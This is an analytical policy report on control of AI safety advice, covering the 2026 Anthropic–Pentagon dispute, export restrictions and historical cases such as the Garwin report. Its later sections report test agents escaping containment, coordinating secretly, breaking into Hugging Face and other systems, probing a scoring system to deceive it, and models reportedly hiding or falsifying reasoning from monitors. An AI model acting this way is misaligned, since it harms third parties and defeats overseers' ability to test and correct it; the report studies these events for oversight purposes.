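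- **Classification.** Szilard complained in 1945 that the army's definition of "secret" included information that might harm the prestige of a government activity. In 1950 the AEC had *Scientific American* destroy 3,000 copies of an issue because of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe.
- **Employment.** The government's files contain two later lists of the petition's signatories, which sort them into "Important" and "Not Important" and often give the date they left the project. Gene Dannen, who transcribed the petition, infers that officials used the lists to punish people. The Nuclear Museum says few signatories could continue in weapons work. The lists don't prove retaliation, since the project was shedding staff after the war anyway.
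- **Access to the decision.** Officials chose which scientists advised the Interim Committee and who carried papers to the president. After the war they also asked scientists not to discuss the bomb in public. By Szilard's account, Compton later explained that the War Department had wanted to get its bill on atomic energy through Congress without "unnecessary discussions".

The last of these controls soon failed. Szilard and his colleagues went to newspapers and members of Congress, and forced a House committee to reopen its hearings. The War Department's bill failed, and in 1946 Congress passed a law that put civilians in charge of atomic energy.

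The government owned the test results, the production figures and the intelligence on Soviet work, and its own employees or contractors could explain all of them. The dissenting scientists of 1945 were short of facts. Franck's committee had to estimate the power of a bomb that another laboratory in the same project was about to test. A government that deals with a private AI laboratory has other controls, but the company may hold the evidence.

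## Anthropic's disputes with the US government in 2026

Anthropic develops the Claude models in its own laboratories, so the US government cannot reassign its scientists or decide who hears their advice, as it could in the Manhattan Project. In early 2026 the company refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. It refused partly because it considered current models too unreliable. In response, the government declared Anthropic a risk to national security. In June the Commerce Department used export rules to restrict two of the company's newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic sued over the Pentagon dispute, and the lawsuits made many of the related emails and memoranda public. The June decision is much less well documented.

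### The two uses that Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the relationship, mostly from undisputed facts. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Military users had their own version, Claude Gov, with looser rules than the commercial one. They could use it for offensive cyber operations, for example, but the contract terms always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing those terms and could not see what the Pentagon asked the model.

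In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Hegseth made the same demand of all AI suppliers in his January 2026 strategy. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the company's position on weapons and surveillance in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for use in weapons, where a mistake could have grave consequences. He also argued that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, and he thought AI made kinds of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. He said these views came from the company's knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". He offered to help the Pentagon move to another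 supplier.

### The ultimatum and the designation

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them and that no supplier would hold a veto. He gave Anthropic until five o'clock on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. Otherwise, he would designate the company a "supply chain risk", or might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel firms to supply what national defence needs. The two threats are hard to reconcile because they treat Anthropic as both a danger to the armed forces and indispensable to them.

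Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, writing that some uses were "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do". The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on social media and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth then accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He ordered the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence.

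Congress created the designation in 2010 to protect sensitive military computer systems. The law applies where an "adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" such a system. Hegseth signed the formal papers on 3 March, using this law and a 2018 law on supply chains for federal purchasing.

The case for the designation rested on a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote one working day after Hegseth's order. Pentagon regulations require the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk. Michael held a different post and was a party to the dispute, as the official negotiating the contract. He wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and he also cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On 4 March, the day after the designation, he emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote,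 "I think we are very close here."

The Pentagon later dropped the claim about sabotage during an operation. Michael repeated it in a court declaration on 17 March, but his next declaration, a week later, discussed only the risk from updates. Anthropic presented undisputed evidence that a deployed model does not change, that the company cannot access it, and that the Pentagon tests each new version before using it.

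### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because challenges to the two laws go to different courts. In California, Lin suspended the government's actions on 26 March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She held that the 2010 law was aimed at covert sabotage and did not apply to a company that stated its terms openly. She also found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond. She wrote that national security did not give the government unlimited power to punish and retaliate against its critics.

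Lin sided with the government in part. She rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she repeated that the Pentagon could choose whichever AI supplier it liked. But the government's lawyers conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for banning contractors from all business with the company.

The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, was more sympathetic to the Pentagon and in April declined to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. The court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing military purchases during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

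On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block tasks the department considered authorised. As ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports, the majority had "no reason to doubt" the company's noble intentions. But it said the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

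Some of the disagreement comes from the wording of the laws. The 2018 law covers suppliers who may "otherwise manipulate" a product, which the majority took to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. A company that trains a model always controls it in that sense, so the definition could apply to any AI supplier the Pentagon has reason to distrust. The constitutional rulings are harder to reconcile. The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, yet it rejected the free speech and due process claims she had accepted.

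The courts also gave different weight to Claude's refusal in 2025 of some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency. The appeals court counted such refusals as evidence that Anthropic could influence how its model behaved, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Lin noted that the agency had been using the commercial version and that Anthropic had fixed the problem. Nothing in the record before her showed that the agency was unhappy with the result.

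Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that American companies now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018, but three cases are a weak basis for a forecast.

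For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it on defence work. Lin's ruling still protects Anthropic's business with other agencies and its business with defence contractors on non-defence work.

### The restriction of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The government kept talking to Anthropic during the lawsuits. In April the company briefed officials on Mythos, and Amodei discussed it at the White House. Lin cited news reports that the NSA and NASA were starting to use Mythos.

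On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department relied on a rarely used export control power, under which giving a foreigner access to a technology can count as exporting it, even inside the United States. The order therefore covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone. The fullest official account is a 3 August letter from five Democratic senators to the administration (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026).

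The department at first cited a national security concern without saying what it was. Officials later described it as a narrow jailbreak, a trick that gets a model past its safeguards for some kinds of request. Even a narrow jailbreak can be serious in a model that is good at cyberattacks. But a ban on foreigners was an odd remedy, because an American criminal could have used the same trick.

Although the Commerce Department issued the order, several people close to the president fought over it, including David Sacks, Scott Bessent and Susie Wiles. According to Transformer, Politico named seven officials who took part in the first response, including Cairncross and Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department. None of the seven was from CAISI. Fall, then CAISI's director, held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday. CAISI's own tests seem to have had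 little effect on the decision. Their results are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether they supported the restriction.

Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access. In March Bessent had announced that his department, the Treasury, was dropping all the company's products. On 26 June the government let a defined group of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June, after 18 days, it lifted the restrictions completely. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had addressed the government's safety concerns, according to NDTV. The two sides had negotiated in private, and Lutnick did not specify in his statement what the company had changed.

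In this dispute the government was more cautious than Anthropic, which had judged the models safe enough to offer to customers. The restriction was therefore not a direct punishment for a safety warning, unless officials used the jailbreak as a pretext to continue the February dispute, and no public document shows that they did.

### OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and the senators' letter

OpenAI limited public access to GPT-5.6 on 26 June after discussions with the administration, whereas Anthropic faced an order that took effect immediately. Transformer describes the OpenAI case as the government delaying the model and then approving it, with CAISI again playing only a minor role.

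Hostility to Anthropic could explain the difference, but so could timing. Anthropic's customers were already using its models, whereas OpenAI could hold back a wider launch. Officials had also just seen how much disruption a sudden order caused. On the day OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6, officials let Anthropic's trusted partners regain access, so they may have settled on limited access as a common approach by then.

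The senators, Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Chris Coons and Mark Kelly, complained that the administration's approach was "ad hoc and unpredictable", but accepted that it might have had real security concerns. They did not accuse it of favouring OpenAI. Warner's office called the responses to the two companies "haphazard" in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026).

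The senators gave the administration 30 days to answer nine questions. They asked how officials would ensure "consistent, risk-based treatment across developers with comparable capabilities", whether outside experts could take part in testing, which agencies judged the risk, and how a company could present technical evidence or appeal. They also asked for the legal basis for changes that officials request informally while an export ban remains possible. Such requests may leave no record, so officials could influence a model without anyone outside the talks knowing.

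The senators argued in their letter that unpredictable restrictions would push customers towards Chinese models. As evidence, they noted that a Chinese laboratory's share price had roughly doubled after the June order. The price may have risen for other reasons, but a hospital or bank that lost access to a model overnight would have good reason to want a supplier less exposed to such orders.

### Was this scientific advice?

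No official commissioned Anthropic's judgement about autonomous weapons, and the company had money at stake. An adviser normally tells officials that a plan is dangerous and leaves the decision to them, but Anthropic made its view a condition of sale.

The government's best argument is that voters elect the president and Congress sets limits on surveillance and war, while a company's terms of service add private rules that nobody voted for. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, Thayer (2026) objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin had underestimated the uncertainty that arises when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. For example, a commander under attack can't depend on a phone call to a supplier, yet Michael said in a court declaration that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had suggested the Pentagon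 call them in real time if it needed an exception.

Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Before the designation, Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use. Still, the incident gave officials some reason to wonder what Anthropic might object to later.

Anthropic's best argument is that it knew Claude's weaknesses from training and testing the model, and refused to sell it for work it considered beyond Claude's abilities. The Pentagon could still ignore the warning and buy elsewhere. In May, Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court that the government could choose not to buy Claude if the model did not meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

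The weapons claim can reasonably be considered scientific advice because tests could show whether it is right. Lin's ruling records no technical rebuttal from the Pentagon, though it also cites no measured error rate from Anthropic. Michael's own memorandum gives the claim some support. It describes AI models as opaque, open to manipulation and liable to "drift", which are also reasons to keep them from choosing targets. JASON's earlier doubts about verifying neural networks also support the claim.

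The surveillance claim is mostly a judgement about law and politics. Engineers can measure whether a model collects more than its user asked for, but they have no special authority on how much the government should know about its citizens. Anthropic also said that giving up its limits would "contradict our deeply held values", which is an honest reason to refuse a contract but not a scientific finding.

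The record more clearly supports Lin's finding that the government retaliated against the company for speaking, at least for the wider ban. Officials pointed out that they acted only after Anthropic refused their terms, even though Amodei had campaigned on AI safety for years. This suggests that the refusal mattered, but the same two restrictions had applied throughout the Pentagon's use of Claude without causing alarm, and Michael's memorandum cited the company's statements to the press as a reason to distrust it. A contract dispute also cannot explain why agencies with no military role, such as the Federal Housing Finance Agency, had to drop Claude, when the Pentagon could have just refused to buy it for its own systems.

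### What the government and the company could each do

The government used or threatened five kinds of control over a laboratory it did not own:

| Control | How officials used it in 2026 | What limited it |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement | Demanded "all lawful uses" as a condition of contracts | The company could turn down the work |
| Designation | Named Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws | One court struck down a designation, another upheld one |
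| Export rules | Cut off foreign users of two models | Disruption for customers, pressure from other officials |
| Compulsory supply | Threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act | Never carried out |
| Access to officials | Forced a former Anthropic researcher, Collin Burns, out of CAISI, but kept meeting the company about Mythos | The government wanted to use the model |

Designation has wider effects than an ordinary purchasing decision. The law blog Notice & Comment observed that the Pentagon could have wound down the relationship through normal procurement, but chose a rarely used law. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $200 million, whereas Anthropic estimated that all the penalties together would cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026. Anthropic is an interested party, but the government offered no evidence against its estimate. More than a hundred business customers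 contacted the company about the government's actions.

Export rules work even faster, because an order can shut down a product worldwide before a court hears the case. However, they are better suited to stopping a release than to forcing a company to provide a service, for which officials would need a contract or the Defense Production Act.

Anthropic could publish its objections, sue and refuse the work. Amodei publicly explained the disagreement two days after meeting Hegseth, whereas the government kept Szilard's petition secret until 1957. The lawsuits forced officials to give their reasons. Former service secretaries, retired officers and employees of OpenAI and Google filed briefs supporting Anthropic, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

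A scientist at CAISI who published a disputed finding without permission could lose her job. She could sue, as Anthropic did, but American courts let the government restrict its employees' speech more than other citizens'. They weigh the employee's right to speak on public matters against the employer's need to run its service. Judge Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the same test can apply to contractors when the government only ends a contract. Lin declined to use it because the government had done far more than that to Anthropic, but said Anthropic would have won under it anyway. A laboratory that loses one contract after criticising the government may therefore have a weaker case than Anthropic's.

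These freedoms also depend on money. Anthropic had other customers and could afford two lawsuits at once, but a smaller company that depended on defence contracts might have given in. In a brief to Lin, 38 people who work in AI argued that the penalties would discourage open debate about the technology's dangers. Trade associations reported that their members feared similar treatment. These predictions come from people who sided with Anthropic, and they are hard to check because companies that keep quiet to protect their contracts are unlikely to say so.

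After Anthropic refused, the Pentagon could still pursue its plans for AI with another supplier. Within hours of the break, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. Amodei told his staff in an internal memo, which soon leaked, that the safeguards in that deal were "safety theater".

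## The Hugging Face break-in, where companies held the evidence

Amodei could publicise his doubts about Claude because Anthropic held the evidence and wanted to share it. A company has less reason to publish evidence of its own failures. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company where developers store and share AI models and data. The public learned of the break-in first from Hugging Face and then from OpenAI. What else anyone could find out depended largely on OpenAI, which held most of the records.

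### From the first warning to the reports

Most of these dates come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | Agents in training left messages for one another and reached the internet without permission | One team inside OpenAI |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to agents misusing an internal server, and they advised that the test could continue | OpenAI's on-call staff |
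| 5 July | Staff found that agents had taken control of that server | OpenAI's responders, though senior security staff did not grasp that agents were communicating |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which cut them off |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack and said it had told law enforcement | The public, but not whose agents were responsible |
| 17 July | OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether the attack had affected its own data | OpenAI still did not suspect its own agents |
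| 20 July | OpenAI connected the attack with an alert from the day before and told Hugging Face | Both companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI admitted responsibility | The public |
| 28 July | OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also used four accounts on other services | The public |
| 26 August | OpenAI published its report, and outside investigators published theirs | The public |

OpenAI acted quickly in telling Hugging Face on the day it made the connection and the public a day later, but its first statement left out the most damaging facts. OpenAI (2026) wrote on 21 July that its security team had discovered the activity internally, and gave no dates. Within days, Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) reported that the company had noticed only well after Hugging Face had contained the attack. The missed warnings from May and June became public five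 weeks after the admission. OpenAI then conceded that some of them "could have triggered an earlier response".

OpenAI probably could not have kept its role secret for long. Hugging Face had its own logs and security staff, and it had disclosed the break-in publicly before OpenAI knew of its own role. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 20 July, Hugging Face replied that its investigation had already found the name of an OpenAI server.

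### What officials heard

Hugging Face, the victim, gave the first known notice to a government. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) mentions a report to law enforcement agencies, and Reuters' sources named the FBI. At that point nobody could tell the FBI that the attack came from an American company's test. OpenAI's account of its initial response lists lawyers, the security firm CrowdStrike, outside investigators and the affected companies, but no government agency, though the company may have told one privately. According to a news report republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, a White House official said that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had been briefed on OpenAI's disclosure, but did not say who briefed him or when.

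Members of Congress mostly had to ask for information. On 31 July the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to request a briefing, but they set no deadline (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026). MacKenzie reports in *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident* that a coalition of AI policy and research leaders wanted the administration to open its own investigation with help from independent auditors.

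Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, raised a more general problem in a letter to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on 5 August. The main model in the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, and Banks argued that most oversight begins too late to catch such a model. He wrote that testing before release is enough for most products, but an AI model can do harm while its developer is still testing it. *Sen. Banks Recommends Oversight of Unreleased AI Models* (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, 2026) reproduces his questions, including what information about unreleased models matters most to national security. Banks asked for a staff briefing within 60 days.

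The White House's testing framework did little to fill this gap. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), officials presented the final version to selected companies in early August but did not let them scan or photograph it. The framework contained no process for reporting incidents to the public. LawAI, a legal research group, said it was "far from clear" whether existing state laws obliged OpenAI to report the break-in.

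### Six days inside OpenAI

OpenAI invited two outside organisations, METR and the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. METR had just called for independent researchers to investigate serious incidents of this kind, The Decoder reported. The two sides agreed terms on 29 July.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out those terms. Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, which they estimate was worth about $400,000.

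The investigators got better access by criticising the sample of evidence OpenAI first gave them. OpenAI had planned one two-day visit. During the first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts, the records of what each agent did and thought, which OpenAI had selected with its own search terms. After the criticism, OpenAI invited them back and supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler and broader search. The investigators estimate that the final collection covers slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the message board they used to coordinate. The investigators revised their report substantially after each return visit, so a report based on the original two days would have been much less reliable.

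Some things remained out of reach. The investigators could ask for data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They could not run the main model, which OpenAI said it had also locked away from its own researchers. They also agreed not to examine several subjects:

- the warnings before 26 June, and the agents' attacks on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July
- whether the agents had used the message board to break into anyone besides Hugging Face
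- whether this was part of a wider pattern, and how training had produced it
- the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its investigation and its planned repairs.

The investigators could therefore assess what the agents did, but little of what the company did. They did not examine why staff let a test continue on 27 June, or whether the repairs would work. They also did not see OpenAI's report before it was published, and their task did not include checking its claims.

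OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, except a general description of the terms. It let them quote thirty excerpts of the agents' reasoning word for word, out of more than a hundred in their private version. It also cut some detail about how the main model was trained. The investigators state at the top of the report that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. Charnock and colleagues had proposed such a statement, but alongside a much narrower right to redact.

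OpenAI also commented on emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some changes in response. They admit in print that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected some of their drafting choices, though they stand by their conclusions. *Frontier AI Auditing* had already described this pressure in general terms.

One weakness of the investigation was its use of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of the transcripts, which were far too long for three people to read in six days. About 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of the same model. The investigators found mistakes and bias in favour of the agents in its analysis, and they could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them. They checked samples by hand and could have checked more in a longer investigation. Another company's model would have had less in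 common with the agents being investigated.

### Why the agents did it

OpenAI and the investigators disagree about the motive. In July OpenAI said its models had broken in to get the test's solutions, and its August report still says they were trying to find or steal answers. The investigators found that the agents could already produce the right answer to any task within hours of making contact with one another. The agents expected the scoring system to check how they had got their answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked so that they could deceive it. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never switched on that check.

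Individual agents may have had different reasons, and on 8 July some asked for test material held on Hugging Face. But the investigators based their account on the agents' own reasoning, and OpenAI had read that account before publishing its own. If the investigators are right, the incident is more worrying for governments, because a model that studies its examiner to hide its cheating casts doubt on tests in general, including those that CAISI and AISI run, whereas stealing answers spoils one test. A developer can also respond to theft by guarding the answers better.

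They also differ over how unusual the incident was. OpenAI called it an outlier caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. But the test's developers estimate that 30–40% of its tasks cannot be solved in the intended way, and several OpenAI researchers told the investigators that these models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May.

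OpenAI's better argument is that customers never use a model in this state, because the company had switched off several safeguards for the test. It reported that the instructions and software it gives ordinary users can make such attacks more than a hundred times less likely. The investigators thought the filters OpenAI uses in its products would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but testing this was outside their remit.

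Outsiders have little material for settling these questions. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the agents' records with sensitive parts removed, according to Fortune (2026). Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report left out the exact instructions the company gave the agents and the messages between them that its staff had shown at a conference earlier in August.

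### Incidents that took longer to come out

In September Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had also attacked a German wiki, and OpenAI confirmed the attack only after that report. According to Fortune (2026), unnamed employees said they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressed employees, but that denial does not address the claim about executives. All the evidence of pressure comes from anonymous sources.

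In a third case, OpenAI's agents gained access in June to a government system, the portal for Australia's public health insurance scheme, Medicare. OpenAI knew by August and reported it to Canberra on 10 September. OpenAI had told Hugging Face on the same day it made the connection, but the Australian government waited at least ten days and perhaps as long as six weeks. OpenAI may have needed some of that time to check its records. The wiki story, published only days before the report to Canberra, may also have made further silence look risky, though the dates alone can't show this. Legislators asked about the access at a parliamentary hearing about three months after it happened. The investigation by METR and Redwood could not have alerted legislators, because its terms excluded other targets.

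In all these cases, private ownership made publication possible without a government's consent. Hugging Face and METR could publish their reports at a time when officials had reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing. The first disclosure also seems to have encouraged others. Anthropic and Meta reported similar escapes within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, and AISI disclosed an incident in its own tests. If the agents had belonged to a state laboratory, officials could have classified the whole incident, as the army did with Szilard's petition.

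But officials who own a laboratory at least have a right to its records. The Australian government had no such right and depended on OpenAI to tell it what had happened to its own portal. A company can hide an incident from the public and every government at once, and is most likely to succeed when the victim has not noticed. Hugging Face had noticed, so OpenAI had little choice but to disclose the break-in. The wiki attack became public because employees talked to reporters.

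### Warnings from laboratory staff

Staff are therefore an important source, although most cannot release documents. In July, laboratory employees published an open letter of warning. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused the two companies of acting irresponsibly. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that he was worried about "self-improving" models that people might be unable to control, and urged colleagues to rethink their work. The same day, Bessent rejected a pause, arguing that China would not pause either, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

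In a November article in *Scoop*, Mills (2026) reported the broadest set of warnings so far, citing more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said both companies had unreleased models that were far more powerful than their products and had been hard or impossible to contain in internal tests. They also said many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. Some sources thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would put profit before safety.

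OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold models back even at a cost. It said it had already delayed early training of one recent model to improve security. In the answers Mills quotes, neither company confirms or disputes the description of its unreleased models.

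The most important of these claims, from Mills's sources, is that the most advanced models sometimes hide their written reasoning or write a false version for the people monitoring them. Researchers now catch much misbehaviour by reading that reasoning before a model acts. If the sources are right, one of OpenAI's main remedies after July is weaker than it looks, because the company promised to monitor this reasoning more closely. METR and Redwood could reconstruct the motive for the attack because the agents had written down their plans to cheat. Outside investigators would learn much less from the same access to a model that disguised its plans.

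Nobody outside the companies can check these accounts, and sources who want a slowdown have a reason to describe the worst tests. But there are many sources, and OpenAI's report confirms that its tests failed to contain a model at least once. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, responded that the public should "hear directly from these employees", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*. Testimony to Congress would let members ask which models the employees meant and what they had seen firsthand.

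### The promise to let evaluators in

The leading companies have offered to let outsiders see more. Amodei wrote in his 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that development was becoming too fast for Anthropic to keep safe. He proposed that companies let outside experts work inside their laboratories as embedded evaluators, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for its competitors, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

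Evaluators with year-round access to a company could learn things that those who arrive after an incident cannot. Someone with access to OpenAI's training runs in late May might have seen the messages that one internal team saw, and asked why nobody had told the people in charge of security. Evaluators with this access would not have to negotiate for each set of records after an incident, or rely on the company's choice of dates.

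The value of the pledges depends on whether evaluators can see models that the company never plans to release, whom they can warn in an emergency, and what they can publish. A general promise leaves these questions open. The terms of the METR investigation would not be enough, because they let OpenAI exclude its own conduct and remove any non-public fact. A company could admit evaluators as promised and still prevent them from telling a government what they found.

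There is little evidence of progress since September. In November, ten weeks after the pledges, Mills asked the two companies about their unreleased models. The answers she quoted were about release requirements and delays to training. Those are changes the companies make and judge themselves, and neither answer mentioned outside evaluators.

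## Laws that force advice into the open or let advisers raise an alarm

Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit evaluators, but they set the terms themselves and can change them. Some laws give outsiders firmer rights. In the United States, anyone can demand government records, committees of outside advisers must normally meet in public, and Congress has its own auditor. The European Union has a panel of scientists who can formally warn regulators about an AI model. A dispute that began in 1969 over an airliner shows that a court can uphold such a right too late for it to help.

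### The secret report on a supersonic airliner

In early 1969 President Nixon was deciding whether the government should keep paying to develop a supersonic passenger aircraft. He asked Lee DuBridge, who directed the White House's Office of Science and Technology (OST), for an "independent assessment". DuBridge convened a panel under the physicist Richard Garwin, which recommended that the government stop funding the aircraft. DuBridge sent Nixon the panel's report with his own evaluation. Other reviews favoured the project, and on 23 September Nixon announced that it would go ahead.

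Henry Reuss, a Democratic congressman from Wisconsin, spent months asking for the report. DuBridge and the White House aide John Ehrlichman refused, saying it contained opinions and recommendations prepared for the president. Two campaigners, one of them Gary Soucie, the executive director of Friends of the Earth, then requested it under the Freedom of Information Act of 1966. The OST refused them too, and they sued. A district judge dismissed the case because he considered the OST part of the president's staff, which the Act did not cover.

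An appeals court reversed that ruling on 13 April 1971. The chief judge, Bazelon (1971), in *Gary A. Soucie et al., Appellants v. Edward E. David, Jr*, reasoned as follows:

1. The OST did more than advise the president. It also had a duty to evaluate federal research programmes, and Congress had expected to get information from it. That made it an agency under the Act. The OST had evidently thought so itself in 1967, when it published instructions for requesting its records.
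2. The Garwin report was a record of that agency, even though the president had asked for the study.
3. The government could therefore withhold the report only under one of the Act's nine exemptions. The most likely one protected internal advice, but it did not protect facts unless they were "inextricably intertwined" with policymaking.

Bazelon sent the case back to the district judge, who could read the report in private and delete anything exempt. Edward David, DuBridge's successor, made that unnecessary by releasing the report on 17 August. Environmental Law Reporter's *Garwin Report release moots Soucie v. David* (1971) reprints his letter, in which he said he wanted to dispel the impression that the government was hiding facts. He added that releasing the report did not imply that the administration supported the panel's views.

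By then the report could no longer affect the decision, because both houses of Congress had voted in March 1971 to stop paying for the aircraft. Garwin had testified against it in 1970 without disclosing his panel's report, so members knew his opinion but had to vote without the analysis the president had received.

In 1973 Nixon abolished the OST and the President's Science Advisory Committee, a panel of outside scientists that had included Garwin. The administration called this a White House reorganisation, but many scientists saw it as punishment for members who had publicly opposed the airliner and missile defences. The court had opened the agency's records, but courts could not make a president keep asking scientists for advice. Congress established a new White House science office by law in 1976.

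### What the Freedom of Information Act can reach

The Act helps most when officials refuse to clear a finished report. A requester does not have to give a reason, the agency has to justify a refusal, and a judge decides afresh whether the refusal was justified. But the Act covers only existing records, so a requester cannot use it to make an agency commission a test or persuade a company to lend a model.

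Three exemptions matter most for advice on AI:

- properly classified information
- trade secrets and confidential business information that the agency obtained from someone else
- internal papers that reflect how officials reached a decision.

The exemption for classified papers is the hardest to overcome. In 1971, 33 members of Congress sued for documents about the environmental dangers of an underground nuclear test in Alaska. According to the Supreme Court transcript, they wanted nine documents, of which three were top secret and three were secret. An appeals court told the trial judge to examine the papers privately, though Environmental Law Reporter's *Mink v. EPA* (1971) notes that the court also relaxed Bazelon's narrow reading somewhat for foreign policy papers meant for the president. The government carried out the test three weeks later. In 1973 the Supreme Court ruled that judges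 could not question a document's classification. Congress gave them that power the next year, but judges still usually defer to officials on national security. A request for the classified cyber tests that Trump ordered in June 2026 would probably fail.

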